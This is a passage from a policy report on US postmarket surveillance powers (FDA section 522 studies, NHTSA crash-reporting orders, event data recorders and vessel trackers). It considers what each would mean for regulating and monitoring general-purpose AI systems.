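GAO classed the 344 studies in the last four rows, 88% of the total, as inactive. That number overstates the failures. If a manufacturer received 22 orders for 22 models of metal hip, it could combine them in one study, and GAO would count the other 21 as inactive. Manufacturers combined 108 studies into 13 larger ones this way. Even without those 108, 236 of the remaining 284 studies (83%) were inactive.

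Most of the 392 studies were also recent when they were counted in February 2015. The FDA had ordered 357 of them from 2011 to 2013, mostly for metal hips and surgical mesh, and a three-year study ordered in 2012 could hardly have finished by then. But little had changed by April 2017. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders* (Iwaishi and Iwasaki, 2020) counted 394 studies in the FDA's database as of that month. Manufacturers had completed 15 of them, and 41 were active. One completed study had led to a recommendation to change a label.

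Iwaishi and Iwasaki conclude that the programme produced little clinical data but took many of the devices off the market. The FDA issued its orders for 510(k)-cleared devices an average of nine years after first clearance, and the longest delay for any device was 36 years. By then a device may be near the end of its commercial life, and withdrawing it may cost the manufacturer less than studying it. Withdrawal protects future patients if the device was dangerous, but it doesn't help people who already have the implant, and it leaves the FDA without an estimate of how often the device causes harm.

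Studies of high-risk devices have a better record. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) followed up 28 devices that received premarket approval in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, manufacturers had completed 25 of the 33 studies that the FDA required. Most section 522 orders concern devices that never went through premarket approval, so these results don't test section 522. A manufacturer that has just won approval is also probably more willing to finish a study, because it wants to sell the device for years. Even so, evidence arrived slowly. Across all the studies of these devices, required or not, the median time from starting a study to reporting its final results was 5.1 years.

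The FDA now issues few 522 orders. In June 2026, its *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders, 12 of them with delayed studies. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who analysed the database in July 2024 could not tell how many patients the studies had enrolled or how long they had lasted, because those fields were missing. Clients had also told the lawyer that people who already use a product see little reason to join a study of it. Officials told GAO that the delays were partly due to trouble enrolling patients.

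### Surgical mesh

Surgeons used to repair pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs press down into the vagina, by inserting synthetic mesh through the vagina. In 2011, the FDA warned of serious complications. Most of these meshes had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, so the agency couldn't have required post-approval studies. It began issuing section 522 orders on January 3, 2012, and had sent 95 of them to 34 manufacturers by February 2013, according to the FDA's timeline. NS Medical Devices, a trade publication, reports that the agency eventually issued 131 orders and that most of the manufacturers then chose to stop selling the mesh.

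In 2016, without waiting for the studies, the FDA moved the mesh into class III, which meant that any company still selling it had to apply for premarket approval by July 2018. In February 2019 an advisory panel set the standard that, after 36 months, mesh should work better than a repair using the patient's own tissue and be about as safe. By then only Boston Scientific and Coloplast were still selling it, Perrone reported for the Associated Press. In April 2019 the FDA found that their data did not give a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and ordered them to stop sales.

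Both companies still had to follow the patients they had enrolled. Boston Scientific's final results came in 2021 and Coloplast's in 2022, about ten years after the first orders. At 36 months, mesh had performed about as well as native tissue repair, with similar safety outcomes. The FDA still considers the benefits too small for the risks, because mesh can erode or become exposed, which can't happen in a repair without mesh.

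Section 522 partly succeeded in this case, because nobody would have seen the three-year results without the duty to continue studies after withdrawal. But the FDA's timeline lists final results from only three studies of prolapse mesh, out of 131 orders. Some orders may have shared a study, but most of the possible evidence was lost when manufacturers left the market early. The withdrawal itself depended on a separate power to demand proof of safety as a condition of staying on the market.

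The 2012 orders also covered mini-slings, a type of mesh for urinary incontinence. The FDA had doubted the safety of mini-slings in 2011, and the studies largely resolved those doubts. In 2024 the agency reported that mini-slings had worked as well as traditional slings over 36 months, with similar rates of further surgery.

### Contaminated duodenoscopes

American doctors use duodenoscopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year, and hospitals clean and reuse most of them. In 2013, public health officials alerted the FDA to drug-resistant infections in patients, and an investigation found that the infections had occurred even where staff had followed the cleaning instructions. On October 5, 2015, the FDA ordered all three manufacturers, Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, to find out how often duodenoscopes were still contaminated after cleaning (dates from FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed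 Duodenoscopes*).

When the FDA sent warning letters in March 2018, 29 months after the orders, Olympus had not begun collecting data and the other two manufacturers had not collected enough, according to Healio's *FDA warns duodenoscope manufacturers to comply with postmarket studies* (2018). In response to the letters, all three companies submitted plans to recruit new sites and collect samples, and by December the agency had interim results.

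FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022) gives the final results. The last column counts samples containing bacteria more often associated with disease, such as *E. coli*.

| Older model | Samples | Contaminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | 859 | 35 | 4.1% |
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | 850 | 56 | 6.6% |
| Pentax ED-3490TK | 794 | 48 | 6.0% |

Fujifilm withdrew its older model before finishing the study. These percentages measure contaminated samples, not infected patients, and most contaminated instruments may never have made anyone ill. But because the number of samples tested was known, the FDA could compare designs, which it could not have done with infection reports.

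A second set of Section 522 studies examined how well staff could follow the cleaning instructions, and many of them struggled. The older models had a permanently attached cap that made crevices at the tip hard to reach. The manufacturers switched to designs with disposable parts and rewrote their instructions, and in 2019 the FDA ordered studies of the new designs too. In interim results for Fujifilm's new model, two of 417 samples tested positive for contamination, a rate of 0.5%. The final rate was 1.1%, still far below the older models' rates.

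Of the two cases, this one better supports giving a regulator the power to order studies. The question was narrow, the manufacturers could answer it with laboratory cultures, and the answer led to a safer product. Still, the FDA did not advise hospitals to start changing to the new designs until August 2019, about four years after the first orders. In June 2026, the FDA's database still listed the studies of Olympus's and Pentax's newer models as delayed, including two that the agency had ordered more than six years earlier.

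### Software and AI-enabled devices

Section 522 applies to software as it does to implants, if the software is a class II or III device and meets one of the four conditions. In June 2026, four of the active orders were for products that automatically adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. The FDA (2023) cleared one of these products, the iLet Dosing Decision Software from the American company Beta Bionics, as a class II device in May 2023, and ordered a study ten months later.

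Beta Bionics' *The ILet Experience Study* has a design close to what an AI regulator might want. The company plans to follow 1,875 people for a year. Participants keep an app running, regularly upload data from the device, answer monthly surveys and supply blood-sugar results from before and during the study. The device data show what the software did, and the surveys and test results help show what happened to the person. Beta Bionics will look especially for dangerously low blood sugar and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

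The study has weaknesses that a similar study of an AI product would share. It has no control group, so Beta Bionics will compare its users with published registry data and an earlier trial, whose patients may differ. People willing to upload data and answer surveys every month may manage their diabetes more carefully than others. If none of the 1,875 participants suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 625 users a year. In June 2026, more than two years after the order, the FDA listed the study as delayed.

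The FDA has also begun to consider how to monitor AI-enabled devices more generally. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public for practical ways to measure how these devices perform in real use, and to detect and correct changes in performance over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Performance can change even if the software does not, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. The agency asked about performance metrics, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians interact with the software. The deadline for comments was December 1 (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

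A request for comment imposes no duty on manufacturers. The FDA can already order a study of a qualifying AI device under section 522, so it seems to lack an agreed method more than legal authority.

### What would carry over to general-purpose AI

Most of the procedure could apply to a chatbot with little change. An agency could order a study at any time after release, approve the plan before data collection begins, set dates for enrolment and make the developer finish the study even if it retires the product. The agency could accept an analysis of existing logs if that would answer the question, and otherwise require the developer to follow real users.

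The legal threshold is harder to transfer to AI. The FDA can use section 522 only on a product that is already a medical device with a risk class, and American law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot that its developer offers for writing, coding and conversation has no class, even if many thousands of people ask it about drug doses. The four conditions also fit chatbots unevenly. Significant use by children would work as a trigger almost word for word, but the conditions about implants and life support would rarely apply. A "failure" with serious consequences is harder to identify in a chatbot than in a broken heart valve, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusional user may be working much as its developer designed it.

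A device's intended use also helps determine which outcome a study measures and what it compares the device with. Mesh is for repairing prolapse, so researchers can compare it with a repair that doesn't use mesh. The same chatbot might draft a contract for one person and discuss suicide with another, and no single comparison covers both. An order would have to specify one use and one question, such as how often adults who ask about a dose go on to take a harmful amount. The duodenoscope orders suggest that narrow questions can produce useful answers, but an agency that asks only those may miss harms that nobody has thought of.

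The developer of a hosted model might find it easier to reach potential participants than a device manufacturer, which has to find its patients through doctors and hospitals. The developer could invite a million users with one message. It would still need their consent to link conversations to medical records, and a person in crisis is unlikely to fill in a monthly survey. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to contact any of its users.

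Section 522's timetable is the part that suits AI least. It allows 15 months before the first patient enrols and up to three years of surveillance after that, which is reasonable for an implant that stays the same for decades. An AI developer could replace its model several times before the study began, so the results would describe a product no longer in use. A study of an AI system would need to start within weeks of the order and record which version gave each answer. To detect harms that build up over years, such as emotional dependence, it would also have to follow the same people across versions.

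## What can the vehicle regulator make companies report, and what do its orders leave out?

The US vehicle regulator gets its evidence much faster than the FDA does. Companies must report a serious crash involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five days of learning of it. NHTSA created this kind of duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which it sent to named companies without first writing a regulation. The order has brought in thousands of crash reports. But NHTSA doesn't use it to collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and companies report only the crashes they hear about.

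### An order in place of a regulation

Section 30166(g)(1)(A) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", under oath if the Secretary chooses. The Secretary has delegated this power to NHTSA, which can issue a special order to one company or a general order to many. If a company refuses, the government can sue it in federal court, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

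In September 2026, NHTSA issued a special order requiring Tesla to show under oath that the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, meets federal safety standards. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, put the amount at stake at $139 million.

The Standing General Order imposes the same reporting requirements on many companies at once. A company must report only after NHTSA serves it with the order. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers such as Ford and BMW, developers of driverless vehicles such as Motional, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Bosch. NHTSA can require reports from the suppliers because it counts driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", which the vehicle safety statute covers.

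A similar order for AI could require reports from the developer of a model, the company that hosts it and the company that builds a product on it. Under earlier versions of NHTSA's order, several companies often reported the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion, so now only one company has to report unless another has materially different information. With AI, multiple reports of the same event might be more useful, because a host and an application developer see different parts of it.

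The main advantage of an order is speed. To write a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them, which can take years. The letter in NHTSA's *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021) asking the White House budget office to approve the order is dated June 28, 2021. NHTSA issued the order the next day, and on June 30 the budget office approved it for six months, according to NHTSA (2021). The agency has since amended the order three times. It can relax an order as quickly as it can create one, and its 2025 amendment mostly reduced what companies must report.

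### The June 2025 version

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, and covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system can do all of the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver has to stay fully engaged. The deadline for reporting a crash depends on which technology was involved and how bad the crash was.

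| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if no other vehicle was involved or the company's vehicle did the striking | No report |

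For example, if a driverless taxi backs into a bollard and does $200 of damage, the company must report it the next month. But if another car bumps the taxi while it is waiting at a light and does $600 of damage, nobody has to report it. Companies also don't have to report a crash in which a Level 2 car scrapes along a wall and needs $8,000 of repairs, as long as no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital.

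The order applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. A rejected attempt to switch the system on also counts. In 2026 NHTSA kept the window at 30 seconds to allow for the handover and for drivers confused about whether they or the software is in control.

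The five-day reporting period starts when a company has notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report what it knows without waiting to verify it and, for a serious crash, file an update the following month if certain facts change. Requiring reports before verification would suit AI incidents well, because a developer that had to confirm that its chatbot caused an injury before reporting it might take months or never report.

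Earlier versions of the order were stricter. They gave companies one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users, and required them to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives the reasons for the longer deadline. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

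NHTSA also dropped a requirement that had more statistical value, that companies with nothing to report file a monthly statement saying so. In the published data, a company that had no crashes now looks the same as one that had crashes but failed to report them.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes most of the rest every month, as its order said it would. Outside researchers would need the software version to see whether an update made a system worse, and the written account to see what the vehicle did. A company has to support each confidentiality claim with a separate letter, and NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel decides.

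A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A report missing for a year could cost the company about $10.2 million, and 100 reports that were each 50 days late could bring it to the maximum.

Complying costs far less. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours of staff time, at a cost of about $250 per report and $2.4 million for the whole industry. The cost is low because the order only requires companies to report facts that have already reached them, which also means it can't answer questions that need new research.

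### Why NHTSA refused to collect mileage

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have made, how many they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns readers about this on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the missing mileage before they could conclude that the crash rate of automated vehicles fell in 2025, although the number of crashes nearly doubled. Their result implies that the vehicles drove about 189 million miles that year. If they drove fewer than 109 million, the crash rate rose.

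From mid-June 2025, an amendment let companies stop reporting minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs. This would have lowered that year's crash count even if nothing had changed on the road, so the amendment may account for some of the fall in the estimated rate.

Mileage data will become more necessary as the industry grows. NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving systems a year over the next three years. Without mileage data, nobody outside the companies will know how much of the increase in crashes comes from bigger fleets.

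In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the order for another three years and received fourteen. William Kenton Marsh, the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, made the most detailed case for reporting incident rates in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Marsh, 2026). He argued that the word "crash" covers both software failures and events that no manufacturer could prevent, such as a driver running into the back of a parked vehicle. He proposed that companies report the miles driven with the system engaged for each safety incident. They would report this figure separately for each combination of four types of road network and three ranges of weather, so that nobody would compare an airport shuttle on a fixed route with a taxi on snowy highways.

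NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It called the order an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and said it was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies. The agency said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it could still ask for mileage when investigating a crash report that raised suspicions.

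The agency never said it lacked the legal power to collect mileage, and it would have had trouble saying so, because asking how many miles a fleet drove last month seems a clear example of a "specific question". The gap in the data therefore comes from a policy decision. The same wording in an AI statute would let a regulator ask for conversation counts but wouldn't require it to.

The objection that reporting mileage would be a burden is weak for driverless fleets. Suppose each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report on automated driving systems filed its mileage every month, and each filing took two hours, as long as a crash report. This would add 1,608 hours a year to the current 19,208, an increase of about 8%. The total would still be far below the 31,319 hours NHTSA estimated for the previous version of the order. Splitting the mileage twelve ways, as Marsh proposed, would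 take more time. The objection is much stronger for Level 2 systems, because the maker of a privately owned car may not know how far its owner drives with the system switched on.

The goal of early warning doesn't seem to justify leaving mileage out either. If a company's crash rate per mile doubles while its fleet drives half as far, the company files the same number of reports as before, and NHTSA has no obvious reason to investigate. The agency can ask for mileage once it suspects a problem, but without mileage it is less likely to suspect one. NHTSA is right that a single strange crash can reveal a defect without mileage data, and in small fleets defects may more often be found this way.

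Parts of Marsh's proposal would also make the data worse. He would include a crash only if the software contributed to it, failed to prevent it or had the chance to mitigate it, and the company would have to make that judgment about its own product. NHTSA deliberately uses a broad definition of a crash to avoid this. Marsh also gets one of his measures backwards by treating fewer miles between unnecessary stops as an improvement. NHTSA could keep its definition of a crash and add only the mileage.

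### Crashes that companies never hear about

A driverless taxi carries many sensors and usually sends data to its operator, so the operator learns of most crashes almost at once. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners. Some alert the manufacturer when an airbag inflates, but others record little about whether the driver-assistance system was engaged and may not send even that. The manufacturers of those cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the system.

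Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable Level 2 crashes in a year. The first learns of 95 through telemetry from its cars, while the second relies on complaints and learns of 30. Both comply fully with the order, but the first appears to have about three times as many crashes. NHTSA warns that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes for this reason. Knowing the mileage would not correct this detection problem, which also affects the harm rates of chatbots.

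Under the order, a company has to update a serious-crash report when it receives new information, but NHTSA does not require it to seek out details. A manufacturer would break no rule by leaving its cars without a data link, and if it improved its telemetry, it would have to report more crashes under its own name. NHTSA does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

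Developers of hosted models can collect data on their systems in use, much like operators of driverless taxis. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the maker of a car with no data link. Hosted developers are still less able to detect harm than taxi operators, because a chatbot's logs usually don't record the harm it causes the way a taxi's sensors record a crash.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of the reports, including third-party checks in real time and tamper-evident cryptographic logs. The agency replied that new design standards for hardware or software fall outside an incident-reporting framework, and also outside the notice on which it had asked for comments. It added that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. So the order doesn't require a vehicle to record anything more than it already does, and each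 report includes a field for what data are available. (The event data recorders in many cars come under separate rules.)

### Near misses

NHTSA counts an event as a crash only if a vehicle hits a person, another vehicle or property. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and a cyclist swerves out of the way in time, the operator has nothing to report. The order does cover a vehicle that contributes to a collision without touching anything itself, for example by braking suddenly in front of two other cars that then collide.

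Marsh wanted companies to report near misses and cases in which the software avoided a crash. NHTSA rejected both requests because of the reporting burden and because it wanted the 2025 amendment to focus on the kinds of report that had most often informed its investigations. It can still open an investigation based on what it learns about non-crash incidents.

People can agree more easily on whether a car hit a cyclist than on whether it nearly did, which is a practical reason for caution about near-miss reports. A company with sensitive software might record a near miss whenever its car brakes hard, while another records only the cases that frightened a passenger. But near misses happen more often than crashes, so counting them can reveal a change in a small fleet's behaviour long before the crash count does.

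Excluding near misses would matter more for AI than it does for vehicles. When a pharmacist catches a chatbot's dosing error, for example, the developer can define the event more precisely than a carmaker can define a near miss, because the wrong dose is in the transcript. An AI order modelled too closely on NHTSA's would leave out the failures that developers are best able to count.

### Early-warning reports and the bar on information a company does not have

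NHTSA already required recurring reports before the Standing General Order. In 2000 Congress added subsection (m) to section 30166, requiring the agency to write regulations on early-warning reporting. Manufacturers must report claims they receive for deaths and serious injuries, along with totals for property damage and information on recalls and similar campaigns. NHTSA can also require other data that might help it identify defects.

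These reports were poorly suited to automated driving. Manufacturers file them quarterly, and a death appears only if someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and companies that only operate vehicles don't report at all. The reports also don't show which vehicles had automated driving or Level 2 systems. A developer that updates its software every few weeks could have replaced the version involved in a crash before NHTSA learned of the crash.

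Subsection (m) also bars NHTSA from imposing unduly burdensome requirements and restricts its disclosure of what it collects. The most important limit for monitoring is in paragraph (4)(B), which bars the regulations from requiring a manufacturer to keep or submit records about "information not in the possession of the manufacturer". If a carmaker has never measured how often its software fails, NHTSA can't use early-warning regulations to make it produce those records.

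On its wording, this bar doesn't cover the Standing General Order. It applies to "the regulations promulgated by the Secretary under paragraph (1)", and NHTSA issued the order under subsection (g), which has no similar limit. A company could argue that because Congress added the bar after creating the power to issue orders, it can't have wanted the agency to avoid the bar by calling a regulation an order. This argument has some merit, but the text favours NHTSA because Congress tied the bar to one set of regulations when it could have applied it to the whole section.

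NHTSA has not needed to demand information that a company lacks, because the order lets the company say so and explain why. Even without the bar, subsection (g) covers "reports or answers", which is much narrower than the FDA's authority to order a study. NHTSA could ask a carmaker how many of its Level 2 cars crashed, but it is much less clear whether the agency could make the carmaker survey 10,000 owners to find out.

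Subsection (e) of the statute also lets NHTSA require manufacturers to keep records so that it can judge whether they have complied with the law. NHTSA could probably use this power to require mileage logs, which driverless fleets are likely to have anyway.

### The Cruise case

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

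Cruise filed its first report the next day. That report and the ten-day update that the order required at the time both described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. In its *Consent Order*, a settlement signed in September 2024, NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

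The parties didn't explain in the settlement how they set the amount. At the current maximum daily penalty, leaving one report uncorrected for 31 days and another for 23 would cost almost exactly $1.5 million. That may be a coincidence, and the payment also settled any claims over Cruise's other crash reports.

NHTSA could learn what had happened without the written report, because Cruise had given it a video of the whole event before filing. An AI regulator might have no comparable record. If a developer described a harmful conversation but left out the worst reply, the regulator would need the transcript to notice.

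The settlement also required Cruise to report much of the data that NHTSA later declined to collect from other companies. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove in each zip code, and whether a safety operator was on board. It had to list important software updates and known traffic violations, including those the police had not ticketed. It also had to explain the benchmarks it used to decide whether its operations were safe enough to expand. These terms were to last two years, and NHTSA could extend them by a year.

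With those reports, NHTSA could calculate Cruise's crash rates by area and compare them before and after an update. The reported traffic violations would have included some near misses. Cruise accepted these terms to settle a case against it, so they don't prove that every company could meet them as easily, but they do weaken the claim that mileage is too hard for a driverless fleet to report. They also show that enforcement is a limited way to get exposure data, because the agency receives the data from one company, for a few years, after something has gone wrong.

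### Paperwork approval and the planned regulation

NHTSA can issue a general order without writing a regulation, but it must still comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The Standing General Order needs approval because it goes to 106 companies, while a special order to one company does not. An order to the thirteen AI developers that Wan and colleagues scored would also cross the threshold.

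For a normal approval, the agency publishes its plans and takes comments for 60 days, then sends the request to OMB and takes comments for another 30. The agency also has to estimate how many hours the questions will take to answer. This process gives companies and the public a regular chance to object to badly designed questions. It probably also discourages agencies from adding questions, since the estimate gives a precise number for the extra hours but not for the value of better data.

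Nobody has to respond to a federal collection of information unless it displays a valid OMB control number. If OMB's approval lapses, a company that fails to report a crash during that time could argue that it owes no report and no penalty, even though NHTSA's order is still in force.

OMB's three-year approval of the order, granted on March 6, 2023, may have lapsed in 2026. In the first of two notices that year, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on March 4, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May 26 it was asking OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" one. The change suggests that the approval expired between the two notices, although NHTSA's supporting statement to OMB still called the request an extension. NHTSA's public data run to May 15, 2026, so the agency kept publishing reports through the spring.

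The order runs for three years from April 24, 2025. NHTSA wants to replace it with a regulation, which would have no expiry date, but the plan is behind schedule. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, reported that the agency would publish a proposal that November. In May 2026 NHTSA was still only planning one. The legal basis it chooses will matter, because a regulation issued under the early-warning provisions could not require information that a manufacturer does not possess.

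The regulation would also give NHTSA another chance to consider mileage, and a separate project might lead the agency to collect it. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess the performance of automated driving systems and intends to identify metrics that "track safety outcomes", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule*. Comparing safety outcomes across fleets of different sizes would require each fleet's mileage.

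## Can a regulator require a product to be built so that it records data?

NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't set design standards, but the agency's separate rules specify what a car's event data recorder must capture. Those rules don't require anyone to send the data to the agency. An agency can therefore have the power to set design requirements without the power to require reporting, or the reverse.

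The American agencies that regulate fishing and share trading have also ordered companies to carry monitoring equipment or build recording systems, largely at their own expense, and companies have challenged those orders in court. The rulings suggest that the statute must contain words that cover equipment or the creation of records, though it doesn't have to name the exact device, and that the agency must show that the new data are worth their cost.

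### Event data recorders in cars

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use, when a car crashes. It is often part of the computer that fires the airbags. The recorder continually overwrites its memory and keeps the data only if the crash is severe enough.

NHTSA's first rule on recorders, published in the Federal Register (2006), did not require carmakers to install them. Any recorder they did install had to capture 15 kinds of data in a standard format and preserve most of them through a crash test, and the carmaker had to make sure that a tool for reading the data was on sale. NHTSA estimated that compliance would cost manufacturers no more than $0.17 per vehicle on average, because cars with recorders already processed most of the data.

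NHTSA first proposed to define a recorder as any device that recorded vehicle or occupant data just before or during a crash. Commenters pointed out that nearly every car stores some data for its own processing, so the definition would in effect have made recorders compulsory. The agency then narrowed it to devices that record a car's motion over time for someone to retrieve after a crash. An AI logging rule could run into the same problem, because almost every server keeps some kind of log.

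In 2012 NHTSA proposed to require event data recorders in most light vehicles. About 92% of 2010 models had some recording ability, and the agency thought the makers of the rest would not add it voluntarily. But by the 2017 model year, 99.6% of new light vehicles had a compliant recorder, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019).

Because NHTSA withdrew the proposed rule, no court had to decide whether a federal safety standard can require a recorder. By law, such a standard must be practicable and meet the need for motor vehicle safety. A carmaker could have argued that a recorder fails this test because it doesn't prevent the crash it records. NHTSA thought the data would improve safety indirectly, by helping it investigate defects and write better standards. Carmakers supported making recorders compulsory but objected to doing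 so through a safety standard.

In 2015 Congress gave NHTSA narrower but more explicit authority, telling it to study how long recorders should record and then set "the appropriate period" by regulation. This covered only recorders "installed in passenger motor vehicles", and Congress didn't require anyone to install them. NHTSA's study found that the existing five-second recording period often missed the start of a driver's braking or steering. In December 2024 the agency extended the period to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten, so a recorder would have to store about 20 times as many readings of each kind.

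Recorders were still optional, so carmakers could respond to a longer recording requirement by switching them off. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, warned that manufacturers might do this if they couldn't redesign a recorder in time, and NHTSA delayed the requirement in response. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), most carmakers will phase in the longer recording between September 2028 and September 2031, which is almost 16 years after Congress asked for it.

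The agency and the industry also disagreed about cost. NHTSA estimated that upgrades would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder, or $13 million to $34 million a year for the whole industry. The trade group estimated $231 million in the first year, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025). About $143 million of that was for development and testing, while NHTSA had mainly priced components. An agency that orders AI developers to add logging should expect a similar dispute, since redesign and testing may cost much more than storage.

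AI developers could avoid an "if fitted" rule more easily than carmakers can, because they could turn off a log by changing a setting. Developers of hosted models have their own reasons to keep logs, including billing and fixing faults, but those logs might not contain what an agency needs to calculate a harm rate, such as which safety filter intervened.

The European Union's general vehicle safety law, Regulation 2019/2144, requires manufacturers to fit recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. NHTSA noted that the matching UN technical standard still requires only five seconds of data at two readings a second. American regulators have chosen a longer recording, but carmakers can still decline to provide it.

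### Recording who was driving

A crash recorder can show that a car braked without showing whether a person or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. This device records when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates to six months of use.

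The same regulation requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents after sale and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. Countries that apply the regulation can enforce both duties through that approval. A manufacturer that leaves out the storage system can't get its vehicle approved, so it has to pay for the system as part of the product. Requiring both recording and reporting solves a problem with the American crash-reporting order, under which companies report whatever their vehicles happen to record.

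The entries contain little more than the kind of event, the reason for it and the time. A comparable log for a chatbot could store the model version, the time and any safety filter that intervened, without keeping the conversation. An agency could use it to count interventions and compare versions, but investigators would often need the conversation to find out what went wrong.

In the United States, a standards group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers asked NHTSA to adopt a technical standard for these storage systems. NHTSA declined in May 2026, partly because Congress's 2015 instruction covered only how long crash recorders should record. The agency was also taking part in UN negotiations on a global rule for automated driving that might include the systems. If the United States votes for such a rule, NHTSA must begin a rulemaking to consider it.

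### Location tracking on charter boats

A regulator that already receives reports may have trouble justifying a device to check them. In July 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, a US agency, issued a rule requiring charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a tracker. The device had to send the boat's position to the government at least once an hour, year-round, with limited exceptions such as time in port. Owners had to pay about $3,000 for it, plus $40 to $75 a month for service. They typically earned about $26,000 a year, so the first year's cost would have taken 13% to 15% of their income.

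The agency relied on the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fishing law. The Act allows fishery plans to require "equipment for such vessels, including devices which may be required to facilitate enforcement", and other measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing a fishery. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023) held that neither provision authorised the trackers.

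The court was willing to assume that a tracker is equipment, but it found that the tracker didn't help to enforce anything in the Act. The Act calls for data on matters such as the catch, the gear and the time and place of fishing, while the tracker showed only where the boat was. Captains already had to declare each trip, and the government's lawyer could not name any inaccurate declarations. On the second provision, Elrod reasoned that a measure is necessary and appropriate only if its benefits reasonably outweigh its costs, including the loss of privacy. Collecting data that the government already had could not justify tracking small businesses' boats every hour, even when the owners were using them for pleasure.

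The court reasoned that trip declarations made the tracker redundant, but the same 2020 rule required those declarations, and the court set aside the whole rule. It also found that the agency had not given fair notice of some business data that captains would have to report. NOAA Fisheries confirmed that the Gulf reporting programme was no longer in effect, so the agency lost both the captains' reports and the device that would have checked them.

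The judges did not decide whether the tracking violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, though Elrod wrote that it "very likely" did. Elrod used the constitutional concern as a reason to read the Act narrowly if its wording was ambiguous. Only two of the three judges joined that discussion and the reading of "necessary and appropriate". All three agreed that the equipment provision did not authorise the trackers and that the agency had broken the law by failing to respond to comments about the Fourth Amendment.

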